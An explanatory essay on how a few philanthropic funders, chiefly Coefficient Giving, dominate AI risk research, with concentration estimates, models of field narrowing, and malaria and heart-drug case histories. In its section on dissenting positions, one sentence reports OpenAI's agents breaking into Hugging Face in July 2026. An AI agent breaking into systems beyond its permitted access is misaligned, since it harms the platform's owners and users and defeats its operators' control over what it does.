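# Protecting heterodox research when a few philanthropic funders dominate a field

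## Who pays for research on AI risk, and what counts as dissent

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, and what might prevent it. It includes technical work on controlling AI systems, tests of what the systems can do, and proposals for law and policy. All of this work depends on views about AI risk strategy, which covers how dangerous advanced AI is, when it will arrive, and what people should do about it, including whether to work with AI companies, slow them or stop them. Companies and a few governments fund some of the research. Philanthropy funds much of the rest, and most of that money passes through a single organisation, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

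The people best able to find a mistake in a large funder's view of AI risk often depend on that funder's money, or hope to. Heterodox research is work whose premises or conclusions contradict those that guide the main funders of its field, and it's the kind of work most at risk when those funders are few. To protect it, reformers have proposed prizes for criticism, studies that opponents design together, anonymity, lotteries among good proposals, budgets split among independent deciders, and long grants. Whether any of these helps depends first on who holds the money and how it reaches a researcher.

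### From donor to grantee

The largest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna. Coefficient Giving does the foundation's work and calls itself its "outsourced foundation staff" in *Who We Are*. It also advises other donors.

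Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the steps behind a grant. A staff member, the grant investigator, usually finds the candidate; open calls for applications are less common. If senior colleagues agree that the idea is worth pursuing, the investigation typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the candidate's time. Managers then decide whether to give conditional approval. If they do, Coefficient sends a formal recommendation to the body that would pay, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation, an affiliated charity, or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends gifts). That body runs legal checks and makes its own decision, and Coefficient cannot legally promise the money until it has done so.

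More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have passed the last step and received funding, and most of the exceptions came at the grantee's own request. Most of the selection happens earlier, in conversations that leave no public record. A donor who has told the adviser which subjects to avoid has no need to turn down grants on them, because the adviser stops recommending them. Good Ventures made such a choice in 2024, when it left several areas of work. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* that they would from then on set a higher bar for grants likely to take up the foundation's limited attention.

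The donors also help lead the organisation that advises them. Most of Coefficient's staff work for two entities, one for research and one for grantmaking, and each has a board of four. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair of both boards and Moskovitz as a member of both, so the couple hold half the seats on each.

Outsiders can find it hard to trace a grant, because several organisations' names may be attached to the same money. When Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant ever, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the charity evaluator GiveWell had done the research, Coefficient was "providing" $212 million, and the money came from Good Ventures. Tax rules can also make it harder to see who influences a group's funding. American public charities have to show that they draw support from the public, and Coefficient Giving tells grantees in its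 *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* that money from its donor-advised funds counts towards that test, while money from the Good Ventures Foundation does not. A research group can therefore look broadly supported while one adviser steers nearly all of its income.

Other donors delegate grant decisions in different ways. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its S-process, several evaluators score applicants separately, and an algorithm turns the scores into grants. On Manifund, an online platform, donors give budgets to regrantors, who make grants at their own discretion. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. One of these, the *Frontier AI Fund*, raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months.

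### How concentrated the money is

The sums below are in millions of dollars. They are best guesses based on public records and funders' announcements, and they leave out what AI companies and governments spend directly.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and other donors | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 350 |
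| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Channel for Jaan Tallinn's giving | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pool of several donors, for urgent gaps | 10 | no figure |
| Manifund | Open platform with regrantors | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants to individuals and new projects | 3 | no figure |
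| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation, a grantmaker since 2026 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 554 | 1,780 |

Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score.

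Coefficient's share of the 2025 total is 400/554, or 72.2%, which adds 5,213 to the index when squared. Longview's 10.8% adds 117, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 6.3% adds 40, Macroscopic's 5.4% adds 29, and the other four funders together add about 8. The index comes to roughly 5,400, equivalent to 1.85 funders of equal size. Nearly all of it comes from Coefficient's share, so the result depends on how accurately that share is known.

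Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is lower than the $400 million in the table. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking put the year's AI commitments at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. The table's total adds up the published grants of two Coefficient funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. With $351 million, the index falls to about 5,070, equivalent to a field with about two equal funders.

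Including missing grants could raise or lower the index. If unpublished grants brought Coefficient's total to $500 million, the index would rise to nearly 6,000. But the count also omits several smaller funders. These include the AI Safety Fund, which had given 11 grantees more than $5 million according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and the Astralis Foundation, whose call for proposals with Macroscopic, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers around $10 million. Five more funders of $10 million each in 2025 would have lowered the index to about 4,560. Longview's private funds report only to their donors, as *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* notes, which makes a better count difficult.

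The rows also overlap, so the field looks more plural than it is. Coefficient has funded BlueDot, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made grants through Manifund. Open Philanthropy's grant records include $16 million in October 2024 for Longview's general support, which Longview may spend on any of its work. Longview makes its own funding decisions, but partly with Open Philanthropy's money.

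The index also counts Coefficient as one funder, although it advises many donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Counting each donor separately would lower the index somewhat, but probably not by much, since earlier money from outside donors had gone mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. For a researcher with an unwelcome idea, the number of advisers matters more than the number of donors, because the same staff decide what all these donors see.

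The estimate for 2026 is less certain. In March, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not grow dramatically during the year. By autumn the AI team was on track to commit over $1 billion, including $352 million committed in August alone. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $2 billion that Coefficient would give away across all causes in 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient allocated half of that total to the charities that GiveWell recommends (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026), and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by autumn. At most $850 million would remain for AI, farm animal welfare and the rest of global health combined.

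The gap may exist partly because the AI figure counts commitments, some of them multi-year, including $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. The $2 billion figure may also be too low. Berger told Smith around the start of September that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025, which would put its spending above $2 billion with four months of the year left.

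The other funders expect to give $780 million in 2026, and the squares of their individual amounts, in millions of dollars, add up to 196,752. If Coefficient gives *x* million dollars, the index is 10,000 × (*x*² + 196,752) / (*x* + 780)².

| Coefficient's AI giving in 2026 | Its share | Index | Equal-sized funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 39% | 2,730 | 3.7 |
| $850 million | 52% | 3,460 | 2.9 |
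| $1,000 million | 56% | 3,780 | 2.6 |

On each of these figures, the field is less concentrated than in 2025. That improvement comes almost entirely from two newcomers to giving at this scale, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, and their figures are uncertain. Longview's figure is double its first half-year total and includes causes other than AI. The OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants when Zaremba described its programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*, and that programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. If both gave half the amounts expected in the table and Coefficient gave its $1 billion, the index would be about 4,830, not far below its 2025 level.

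A funder is dominant if it is so large that most of its grantees could not replace its money if it left. A large market share alone is not enough. Coefficient clearly met this test in 2025. All the other funders in the table gave $154 million between them, so to replace even half of Coefficient's $400 million, they would have had to more than double their giving and spend every extra dollar on its former grantees. For 2026, they would need to increase their giving by about two thirds, which would still be hard to do at short notice. Open Philanthropy's own staff called this reliance on one funder a structural risk in *An update from Good Ventures*. The alternatives are also not fully independent of one another, since the fortunes behind several of them may fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends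 on AI.

### Who disagrees with the main funders

A view counts as heterodox here if it departs from the main funders' premises, whether or not it is right. Those premises are mostly Coefficient's. Its AI team thinks that AI capable of transforming the world may arrive within the next few years and that the world isn't ready, though the team's head thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if that takes longer. Coefficient funds a range of approaches, and Berger writes that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Some of the work it funds needs AI companies' cooperation. In July 2026, for example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood, a Coefficient grantee, to help analyse what had happened.

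At least seven positions conflict with these premises or with the choices that Good Ventures has made.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as an ordinary technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades, as fast as people and institutions adapt, and they favor making society more resilient over imposing drastic controls on the technology. If they are right, many AI risk researchers are preparing for the wrong problem.

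Dissenters can also take the danger seriously but expect it later. The researcher Ege Erdil has argued that AI able to do most human work will arrive later than many expect. This disagreement affects grants because a funder who expects the decisive years soon will favour projects that produce results quickly. Erdil made part of this case while at Epoch AI, which Coefficient funds, so a researcher can hold a heterodox view at a funded organisation.

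A third group wants AI development to halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that nobody knows how to build superhuman AI without losing control of it, so governments should agree to stop anyone from trying. In their view, research that makes current AI development somewhat safer is at best a side issue, and at worst it reassures people who ought to be alarmed.

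People who oppose working with AI companies often also support a halt, but the two positions are separate. Those opposed to working with the companies think that safety researchers who join or help them give them talent and respectability. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, holds a version of this view. In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed interested only in approaches to safety that allow them to scale up as quickly as possible.

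Critics of longtermism dispute a moral view, that improving the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do today. This view has long been one of the reasons for putting extinction risks ahead of present suffering. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction often undermines this reasoning. If the risk stays high, humanity's expected future is short, and getting through this century safely is worth less than longtermists suppose. Their argument works only if the risk later drops to a very low level, which they would have to show. Someone can accept Thorstad's criticism and still work on AI risk for the sake of people now alive.

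The last two positions concern what belongs in the field. Right-of-centre policy groups, such as the Foundation for American Innovation, approach AI through conservative or libertarian ideas about the state. Researchers on the welfare of digital minds, among them Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, ask whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. For a time, Good Ventures avoided funding work on digital minds and some right-of-centre work. In October 2025 it became open to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre work, case by case. A position can therefore become heterodox, or stop being so, because a donor changes its mind, without any new finding about the question.

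Researchers without money from Good Ventures can have other support. Narayanan and Thorstad have university posts. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, has committed $500 million over five years to giving civil society a say in how AI changes American life (Almeida 2026). One member, the MacArthur Foundation, has given $2 million to AI Now, an institute critical of the large technology companies. Longview runs a fund for work on digital sentience, and Macroscopic also supports AI welfare. Tallinn favours restrictions on AI, so a proposal to slow development is close to his priorities, though awkward for another large funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes about $1.6 million for MIRI, $1.3 million for Lightcone and $0.8 million for the Foundation for American Innovation.

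These sums are much smaller than those Coefficient's largest grantees receive, and they can come with conditions. Of MIRI's $1.6 million, $1.4 million was a matching pledge, payable only as other donors gave. The camps also overlap. Habryka, a persistent critic of Good Ventures and its adviser, announced Lightcone Commons in 2026, and Moskovitz is among its first donors. Coefficient's staff say they have funded hundreds of people who disagree with them on fundamental points.

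### Four questions for any protection

A funder can sincerely welcome criticism and still leave its critics without enough income to live on. The same four questions, applied to each proposed protection, are meant to distinguish welcoming criticism from supporting critics financially. They were written for this comparison and are not an established test.

1. Does it pay dissenters enough to keep working? A prize may cover a few weeks of writing. A research programme needs salaries for years, and often computing power as well.
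2. Does someone other than the funder decide? Outside judges count for less if the funder picks them, sets their criteria or can overrule them.
3. Can it change a grant or a plan? Criticism may be published, praised and paid for while every budget stays as it was.
4. Does it survive results the funder dislikes? The test comes when a project reaches an unwelcome conclusion and its authors need the next grant, the right to publish, or another donor willing to take over.

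## How a dominant funder can narrow a field

A dominant funder can narrow a field without asking anyone to change their conclusions. Some applicants leave the field when it rejects them. Other researchers guess what it wants and keep ideas that don't fit to themselves. Reviewers who depend on its funding may share its outlook, and its calls for proposals draw people towards some questions and away from others. The loss of rejected applicants has been formally modelled and documented in a case from medicine, but the evidence for the other effects is mostly indirect.

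### Selection without pressure

Suppose 100 researchers use approach A, 100 use approach B, and all of them depend on one funder. In each round, the funder renews 60% of the A grants and 30% of the B grants, and anyone who loses a grant leaves the field. After three rounds, about 22 A researchers and 3 B researchers remain, and A has 89% of the field. Nobody has changed their mind, and the funder may never have meant to favour A. Perhaps its staff know that kind of work better and find the proposals easier to follow.

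Newcomers can slow this drift if they fill every empty place and split evenly between the approaches. A's share then levels off at about 64%. If they instead learn their approach from those who remain, A's share still reaches 89% after three rounds, as before.

Other funders help only if their preferences differ. Ten funders who each renewed 60% of A and 30% of B would still leave A with 89% of the field after three rounds. If one funder with 72% of the money (Coefficient Giving's share in 2025) preferred A and the rest preferred B just as strongly, A would end up with 71%. This assumes that researchers apply to funders in proportion to their money, which makes the chance of renewal about 52% for A and 38% for B.

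*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) describes how drug manufacturers misled heart medicine by choosing which researchers to fund. In the 1970s the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs could make the irregularity worse. Lown's group judged drugs by whether patients survived. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. Manufacturers paid for this work and didn't need to attack researchers whose views were inconvenient. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

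Morganroth held the same views before and after taking the companies' money. But the money made such researchers more productive, which led to them writing textbooks and sitting on government advisory panels. Their measure became the standard one, even among scientists without industry funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

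Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which money cannot sway researchers, to rule that out as an explanation. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each researcher runs trials of whichever treatment seems better, then uses Bayes' rule to update that belief based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. The researchers define success in slightly different ways, so the worse treatment looks good by some of their methods. Occasionally one researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, most likely one who runs many trials.

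A company then pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method favors the worse treatment by more than a set margin. The payments don't change anyone's method or directly affect anyone's beliefs, but the more the company spends, the less likely the group is to settle on the better treatment.

Adding an independent public funder improved matters when that funder ignored the trials the company had paid for. It made matters worse when the funder rewarded the most productive researchers, because some of them owed their productivity to the company. A new donor to AI risk research could repeat that mistake by choosing grantees on their track records, since a long record may partly reflect the dominant funder's earlier choices.

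The model supports the case for diversity less than it first seems to. Even without a company, groups whose methods varied more were less likely to find the better treatment. Holman and Bruner also assume that the company favours the wrong answer. If a funder favoured the right one, the same process would lead the group towards the truth. Selection explains how a funder's mistake could spread through a field of honest people, but not whether a given funder is mistaken.

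### Settling on an answer too early

A field can also go wrong without a funder's influence. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who share their results and found that, in some circumstances, a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's experiments.

*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) explains the model by comparing theories to slot machines, each of which pays out at an unknown rate. Scientists play the machine they think is best and watch their own results and their colleagues'. The better machine may start with an unlucky losing run. If everyone sees that run, they may all switch, and then nobody produces the results that would reveal the error. In a loosely connected community, some scientists don't see the losing run and keep playing long enough to learn the machine's true rate.

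Stopping early can easily mislead. If the two treatments above, with success rates of 50% and 45%, are each tried 100 times, the worse one has the better record more than a fifth of the time. After 1,000 trials of each, this happens about 1% of the time.

A dominant funder could stop the trials as effectively as a general loss of interest. Some researchers might still believe in the abandoned theory but have no money to test it. This argument extends Zollman's model, which does not include grants, but both depend on the fact that evidence about a theory arrives only while someone is working on it.

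Later research casts doubt on the model's best-known historical example. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, but he used a stain that showed them poorly. According to the familiar story, this one study persuaded doctors to drop the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, which Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proved right in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong microbes, others had failed to repeat their results, and surgery to reduce stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other historical cases of harm from too much communication will be hard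 to find.

Critics have also questioned how widely the result applies. Wu and O'Connor report that limiting communication helps mainly with hard problems, where it also wastes the most time because scientists fail to learn from good data. There is more support for the broader finding that groups do better when they try several options before agreeing. This holds across many versions of the model, whether the delay comes from poor communication, stubbornness or mild bias towards one's own view. But too much of any of these can leave a community permanently divided, with some members still pursuing the worse option.

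### The deterrent effect of eminence

When people hold back a view or project because they expect a funder or colleague to dislike it, this self-censorship leaves almost no record, unlike a rejected proposal. One indirect way to detect it is to see what happens when someone others might hesitate to challenge is suddenly gone.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that a scientist had led in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to find the articles closest to it in content, and treated each group as a subfield. This gave 3,076 subfields. They then measured how publication in these subfields changed after each death, relative to 31,142 subfields of living eminent scientists, leaving out the eminent scientists'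 own papers. They matched the two sets of subfields on factors such as the scientist's age and the paper's journal, year and citations.

After star scientists died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. Five years after a death, the increase had offset the decline. Most of the growth came from scientists who had previously published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited.

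Few of the stars had been in a position to block their rivals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three edited journals. Newcomers arrived mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the prospect of challenging such a person had kept outsiders away.

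That inference is less secure than the main result. The timing of the deaths is good evidence that the deaths caused the changes in publication. The comparison between more and less eminent stars is only a correlation, as the economists stress, and eminent people may work in subfields that differ in other ways.

The parallel with a dominant funder is also loose. A funder controls money that most of these stars did not, so it might deter people more strongly, but it can announce that it welcomes disagreement and fund some of it. The newcomers' total output did not rise after the deaths, which means that they had been working on other subjects while the stars lived and then moved over. A researcher who fears offending the main funder of a small field may have no comparable subject to move to.

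### Reviewers who share a funder

Expert review may give applicants less protection from a funder's tastes when that funder dominates the field. Many of the people qualified to review a proposal have won the funder's grants themselves, so they have come through the same selection as everyone else still in the field. A reviewer may also hesitate to endorse work that implies the funder has wasted its money, including on the reviewer's own project.

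The deaths of the star scientists provide some evidence that allies can guard a subfield. After a star died, outsiders' work grew less where more of the star's collaborators had recently sat on NIH panels, or where collaborators held more of the subfield's funding. These differences were not always statistically significant, and Azoulay and colleagues treat them as suggestive. Wu and O'Connor point to a more ordinary bias. Reviewers tend to prefer proposals that look promising, safe and familiar, and a heterodox proposal is unlikely to look that way to people trained in the prevailing approach.

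Shared reviewers can also cancel much of the benefit of having several funders. Suppose an unusual proposal has a 30% chance of being accepted by each of three funders. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is 66%. If all three ask the same expert and follow the advice, the chance is 30%, the same as with a single funder.

### Calls for proposals and the choice of questions

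A funder influences research before anyone applies, by deciding what it will pay for. If it asks how governments should prepare for AI that may transform the world within a few years, a researcher who expects change over decades can offer little except an objection to the question. Many such researchers will not apply, so the funder will have no rejected applications from them. At Coefficient, staff usually find the candidates, so much of the agenda depends on whom they think to contact.

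The drug manufacturers also set an agenda by convening a conference on how regulators should evaluate the heart drugs. Holman and Bruner recount that the companies arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring whether the drugs prevented deaths would be "unreasonably expensive", and another rejected the Harvard group's system for grading patients. Researchers with other views attended, but the organisers didn't give them speaking slots. The discussion of method that the companies paid for helped determine what later evidence would look like.

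Computer science offers a larger-scale test. If money steers topics, company-funded papers should cover a narrower range than others. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, based on the funders each paper acknowledged. Companies had funded about 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with none.

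The evidence of narrowing is weaker. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to ten fields of study, compared with 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded papers. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers two percentage points more than the average across funding types would suggest. But the other two groups cited papers of their own kind at rates even further above average, so this insularity is not specific to company funding.

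Gnewuch and Ruas also cannot show that the money caused the differences. Companies may pick researchers who are already well known, and they produce tools that everybody has to cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Finally, there are many companies and they compete, so this evidence is much more informative about commercial money than about what happens when one funder dominates.

### Few recipients or few funders

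In debates about research funding, "concentration" can mean that money goes to few recipients or that it comes from few sources, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. A single foundation that gives a thousand small grants spreads its money widely, yet all thousand grantees depend on it. A famous laboratory may receive most of a field's money but get it from fifty donors. For heterodox research, the number of sources matters more, because it determines how many other funders a researcher can turn to after one refuses.

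More of the research concerns concentration among recipients. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers and defined concentration as giving larger shares to fewer individuals and groups. Most of the papers favoured spreading the money more widely. Of the 92, 24 had data on grant size and performance, and most of these found that returns levelled off or diminished above some threshold, which varied by field and country. Another 28 were short opinion pieces, comments or blog posts, so the number of papers on each side partly reflects opinion.

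*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) compared the grants of 12,720 Quebec researchers between 1998 and 2012 with what they published. In health and the social sciences, about a fifth of the researchers held 80% of the money. The analysis fits the equation ln *Q* = ln *α* + *β* ln *K*, where *Q* is output and *K* is funding. If *β* is below 1, doubling the money yields less than double the output. For the number of papers, *β* was 0.25 in health, 0.32 in natural science and engineering, and 0.19 in social science, so doubling a researcher's funding went with only 19%, 25% and 14% more papers, respectively.

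The size of this effect depends heavily on a few unusual researchers. When Mongeon and colleagues removed outliers, *β* for papers in natural science and engineering rose to 0.92, close to constant returns. For the most highly cited papers in those fields, *β* rose to 1.22, which means increasing returns. *β* stayed well below 1 in health and social science.

These findings don't show how a dominant funder affects a field, because the Quebec grants came from more than 900 organisations and the analysis did not examine what would have happened with fewer. It measured papers and citations, which can hold steady while a field loses its minority views. The findings give Coefficient a reason to consider smaller grants to more groups, but they don't support increasing the number of grantmakers.

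There is almost no causal evidence on how the number of funders itself affects a field. Holman and Bruner offer a history and a simulation. The star scientists' deaths changed who led a subfield, but most of its researchers continued to get most of their money from the NIH. A proper test would compare changes in the range of views in fields that a large funder entered or left, for reasons unrelated to the research, with changes in similar fields. The available case histories, such as those of malaria and nuclear weapons policy, have no control group. The claim that a dominant funder narrows a field therefore rests on plausible mechanisms and analogies, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

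### What concentration has in its favour

A large funder can afford specialists. Someone who spends all year on AI risk can judge technical proposals that a generalist couldn't, and can notice when two groups are about to do the same work. Ten donors with a tenth of the money each would each need their own team of specialists. If they shared a team to save money, they would lose much of their independence.

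Young fields may also need some gatekeeping, since a field that reconsiders its basic premises with every grant may never get far enough to test them. Azoulay and colleagues point out that gatekeeping can help at the start, when shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's results. For that reason, they decline to draw policy conclusions from their findings.

One funder could protect variety better than many could, because when there are many, each may back the current favourite and assume that somebody else is covering the alternatives. Wu and O'Connor suggest that a central funder give most of its money to the leading theories, reserve smaller sums for the less promising ones, and keep unpopular laboratories going with long grants. This plan requires the funder to keep paying for work that its own staff expect to fail, and to rank theories even though experts often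 disagree about which are promising. That disagreement is one argument for choosing some projects by lot, which the philosopher Shahar Avin has modelled.

The argument from speed is harder to assess. Zollman's simulations consistently show that communities that reach the right answer more reliably also take longer to reach it. Delay does harm when people must act on the answer, and interested parties can exploit it, as tobacco companies did when they paid for research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung disease. If transformative AI is only a few years away, the field may have no time for a long search. But the amount of time left is one of the main things that dissenters from the funders' AI risk strategy dispute. A funder that justifies moving fast by citing short timelines has already taken a side in that dispute, and if it is wrong, the people it declined to fund are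 the most likely to know why.

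## Malaria and nuclear weapons policy under a few foundations

Malaria research and nuclear weapons policy came to depend on a few foundations before AI risk research did. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation became the leading donor to malaria research after 2000. It stayed in the field, and a senior official complained about its power. From the 1980s, the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for much of the independent work on nuclear weapons policy, but one of the field's two largest donors later left.

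### The malaria memo

In the late 1990s the world spent as little as $84 million a year on malaria research. Most of it came from the US military and health institutes and from European governments and foundations, and drug makers had largely abandoned the field. The Gates Foundation then spent about $1.2 billion between 2000 and early 2008, or roughly $150 million a year. If the older funders kept spending $84 million a year, Gates supplied about 64% of malaria research funding, not far below Coefficient's 72% of AI risk funding in 2025.

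That share is a rough guide. The sums come from McNeil's 2008 New York Times report, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) gives the $84 million as the average for the 1990s, not a low point. According to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*, the $1.2 billion also paid for fighting the disease in the field, which would make Gates's share of research smaller.

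In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the malaria chief of the World Health Organization (WHO), wrote a memo about the Gates Foundation to WHO's head, Margaret Chan. Kochi called the foundation's money crucial but warned of "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences". He wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked. Each had an interest in protecting the others' work, he argued, so it was becoming hard to find independent reviewers for proposals. Kochi also objected that the foundation wanted the research it favoured to guide WHO's recommendations, and that it answered to nobody but itself.

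McNeil quotes only one piece of evidence from the memo, a dispute over a preventive treatment for infants. The newspaper's account includes no count of rejected proposals and no names of scientists who had lost grants for disagreeing.

Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that it encouraged outside review and did not hold scientists captive. A WHO spokeswoman said the memo expressed one department's view, and that the committees that set policy included people without Gates money. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right" and described Gates-financed policy groups as cowed into groupthink. But he believed that scientists feared the head of the foundation's malaria programme, not the foundation itself. Yamada called Attaran's description of her inaccurate. If Attaran was right, one official's manner affected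 what people across the field were willing to say. That could hardly happen where scientists had several other donors to approach.

Both critics drew their salaries elsewhere, Kochi from the United Nations and Attaran from a university. Other scientists complained to the newspaper only in private. Even an outside salary gave limited protection. Kochi had earlier lost his job running WHO's tuberculosis work, partly because he had offended donors such as the Rockefeller Foundation.

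A broader criticism followed in 2009, when David McCoy and colleagues analysed 1,094 of the foundation's global health grants in *The Lancet*. The grants were worth $8.95 billion, and 65% of the money went to 20 organisations, according to KFF Health News' *Study Examines Gates Foundation’s Influence on Global Health*. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the foundation chose grantees through personal networks, without independent peer review.

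Several malaria grantees disagreed in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, a letter to the journal. They wrote that their close relations with the foundation's staff had not made the review of their proposals less rigorous, and that in six programmes McCoy's team had counted as European or American, most of the money had gone to developing countries. The grantees knew the process firsthand, though they also depended on the foundation. Their letter answers McCoy better than it answers Kochi, who complained that reviewers shared a funder with the people they reviewed, a defect that even a thorough review can have.

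### How the infant-treatment dispute ended

In the treatment that Kochi cited, health workers give babies a dose of an antimalarial drug at vaccination visits, whether or not the babies are infected. *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) reconstructed the dispute from documents and 29 interviews with foundation staff, researchers, WHO officials and members of its advisory committees.

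After a trial in Tanzania reported 59% fewer bouts of malaria in 2001, researchers formed a consortium with Gates money in 2003. They promised enough evidence for a policy recommendation by the end of 2005 and a treatment in use by the end of 2008. In 2005, WHO's malaria department began hosting the consortium's "policy platform", so the agency that would judge the evidence had joined the group producing it.

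In October 2006 WHO's experts recommended the treatment, although three of the trials were still unpublished. Early in 2007 the remaining trials reported severe adverse reactions that the earlier ones had not. WHO cancelled the next stage of approval, and in October its experts withdrew their recommendation until they had more data. The foundation had meanwhile commissioned its own review from the US Institute of Medicine. Several interviewees thought this was irritating at best and damaging to WHO at worst. The institute reported in July 2008 that the treatment deserved further investment, and WHO's experts endorsed it in April 2009. By then the combined trials showed a protective effect of 30%, about half that found in the first trial.

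Kochi was right that there had been pressure. One interviewee remembered some researchers and some of the foundation's staff being aggressive, and WHO responding just as aggressively. But WHO held out for 18 months after its experts changed their minds, and interviewees doubted that the institute's review had influenced the final decision. The treatment Kochi cited as an example of undue influence also eventually passed WHO's own review.

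The foundation also paid for trials of a similar treatment for children under five in parts of West Africa where malaria is highly seasonal. WHO recommended this treatment six years after the first trial, compared with eight for the infant treatment, and interviewees recalled little conflict. These researchers had formed no consortium with a policy goal, and WHO advised them without joining them. Their results were also stronger, with a combined protective effect of 75%, which must explain part of the difference. The donor's size can't explain why one process was bitter and the other calm, because the same donor and agency were involved in both. It probably mattered more that the infant treatment's researchers had promised their funder a policy by a certain date.

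D'Souza and Parkhurst held their interviews in 2014 and 2015, several years after the events, and studied how WHO used evidence. They did not examine which research went unfunded.

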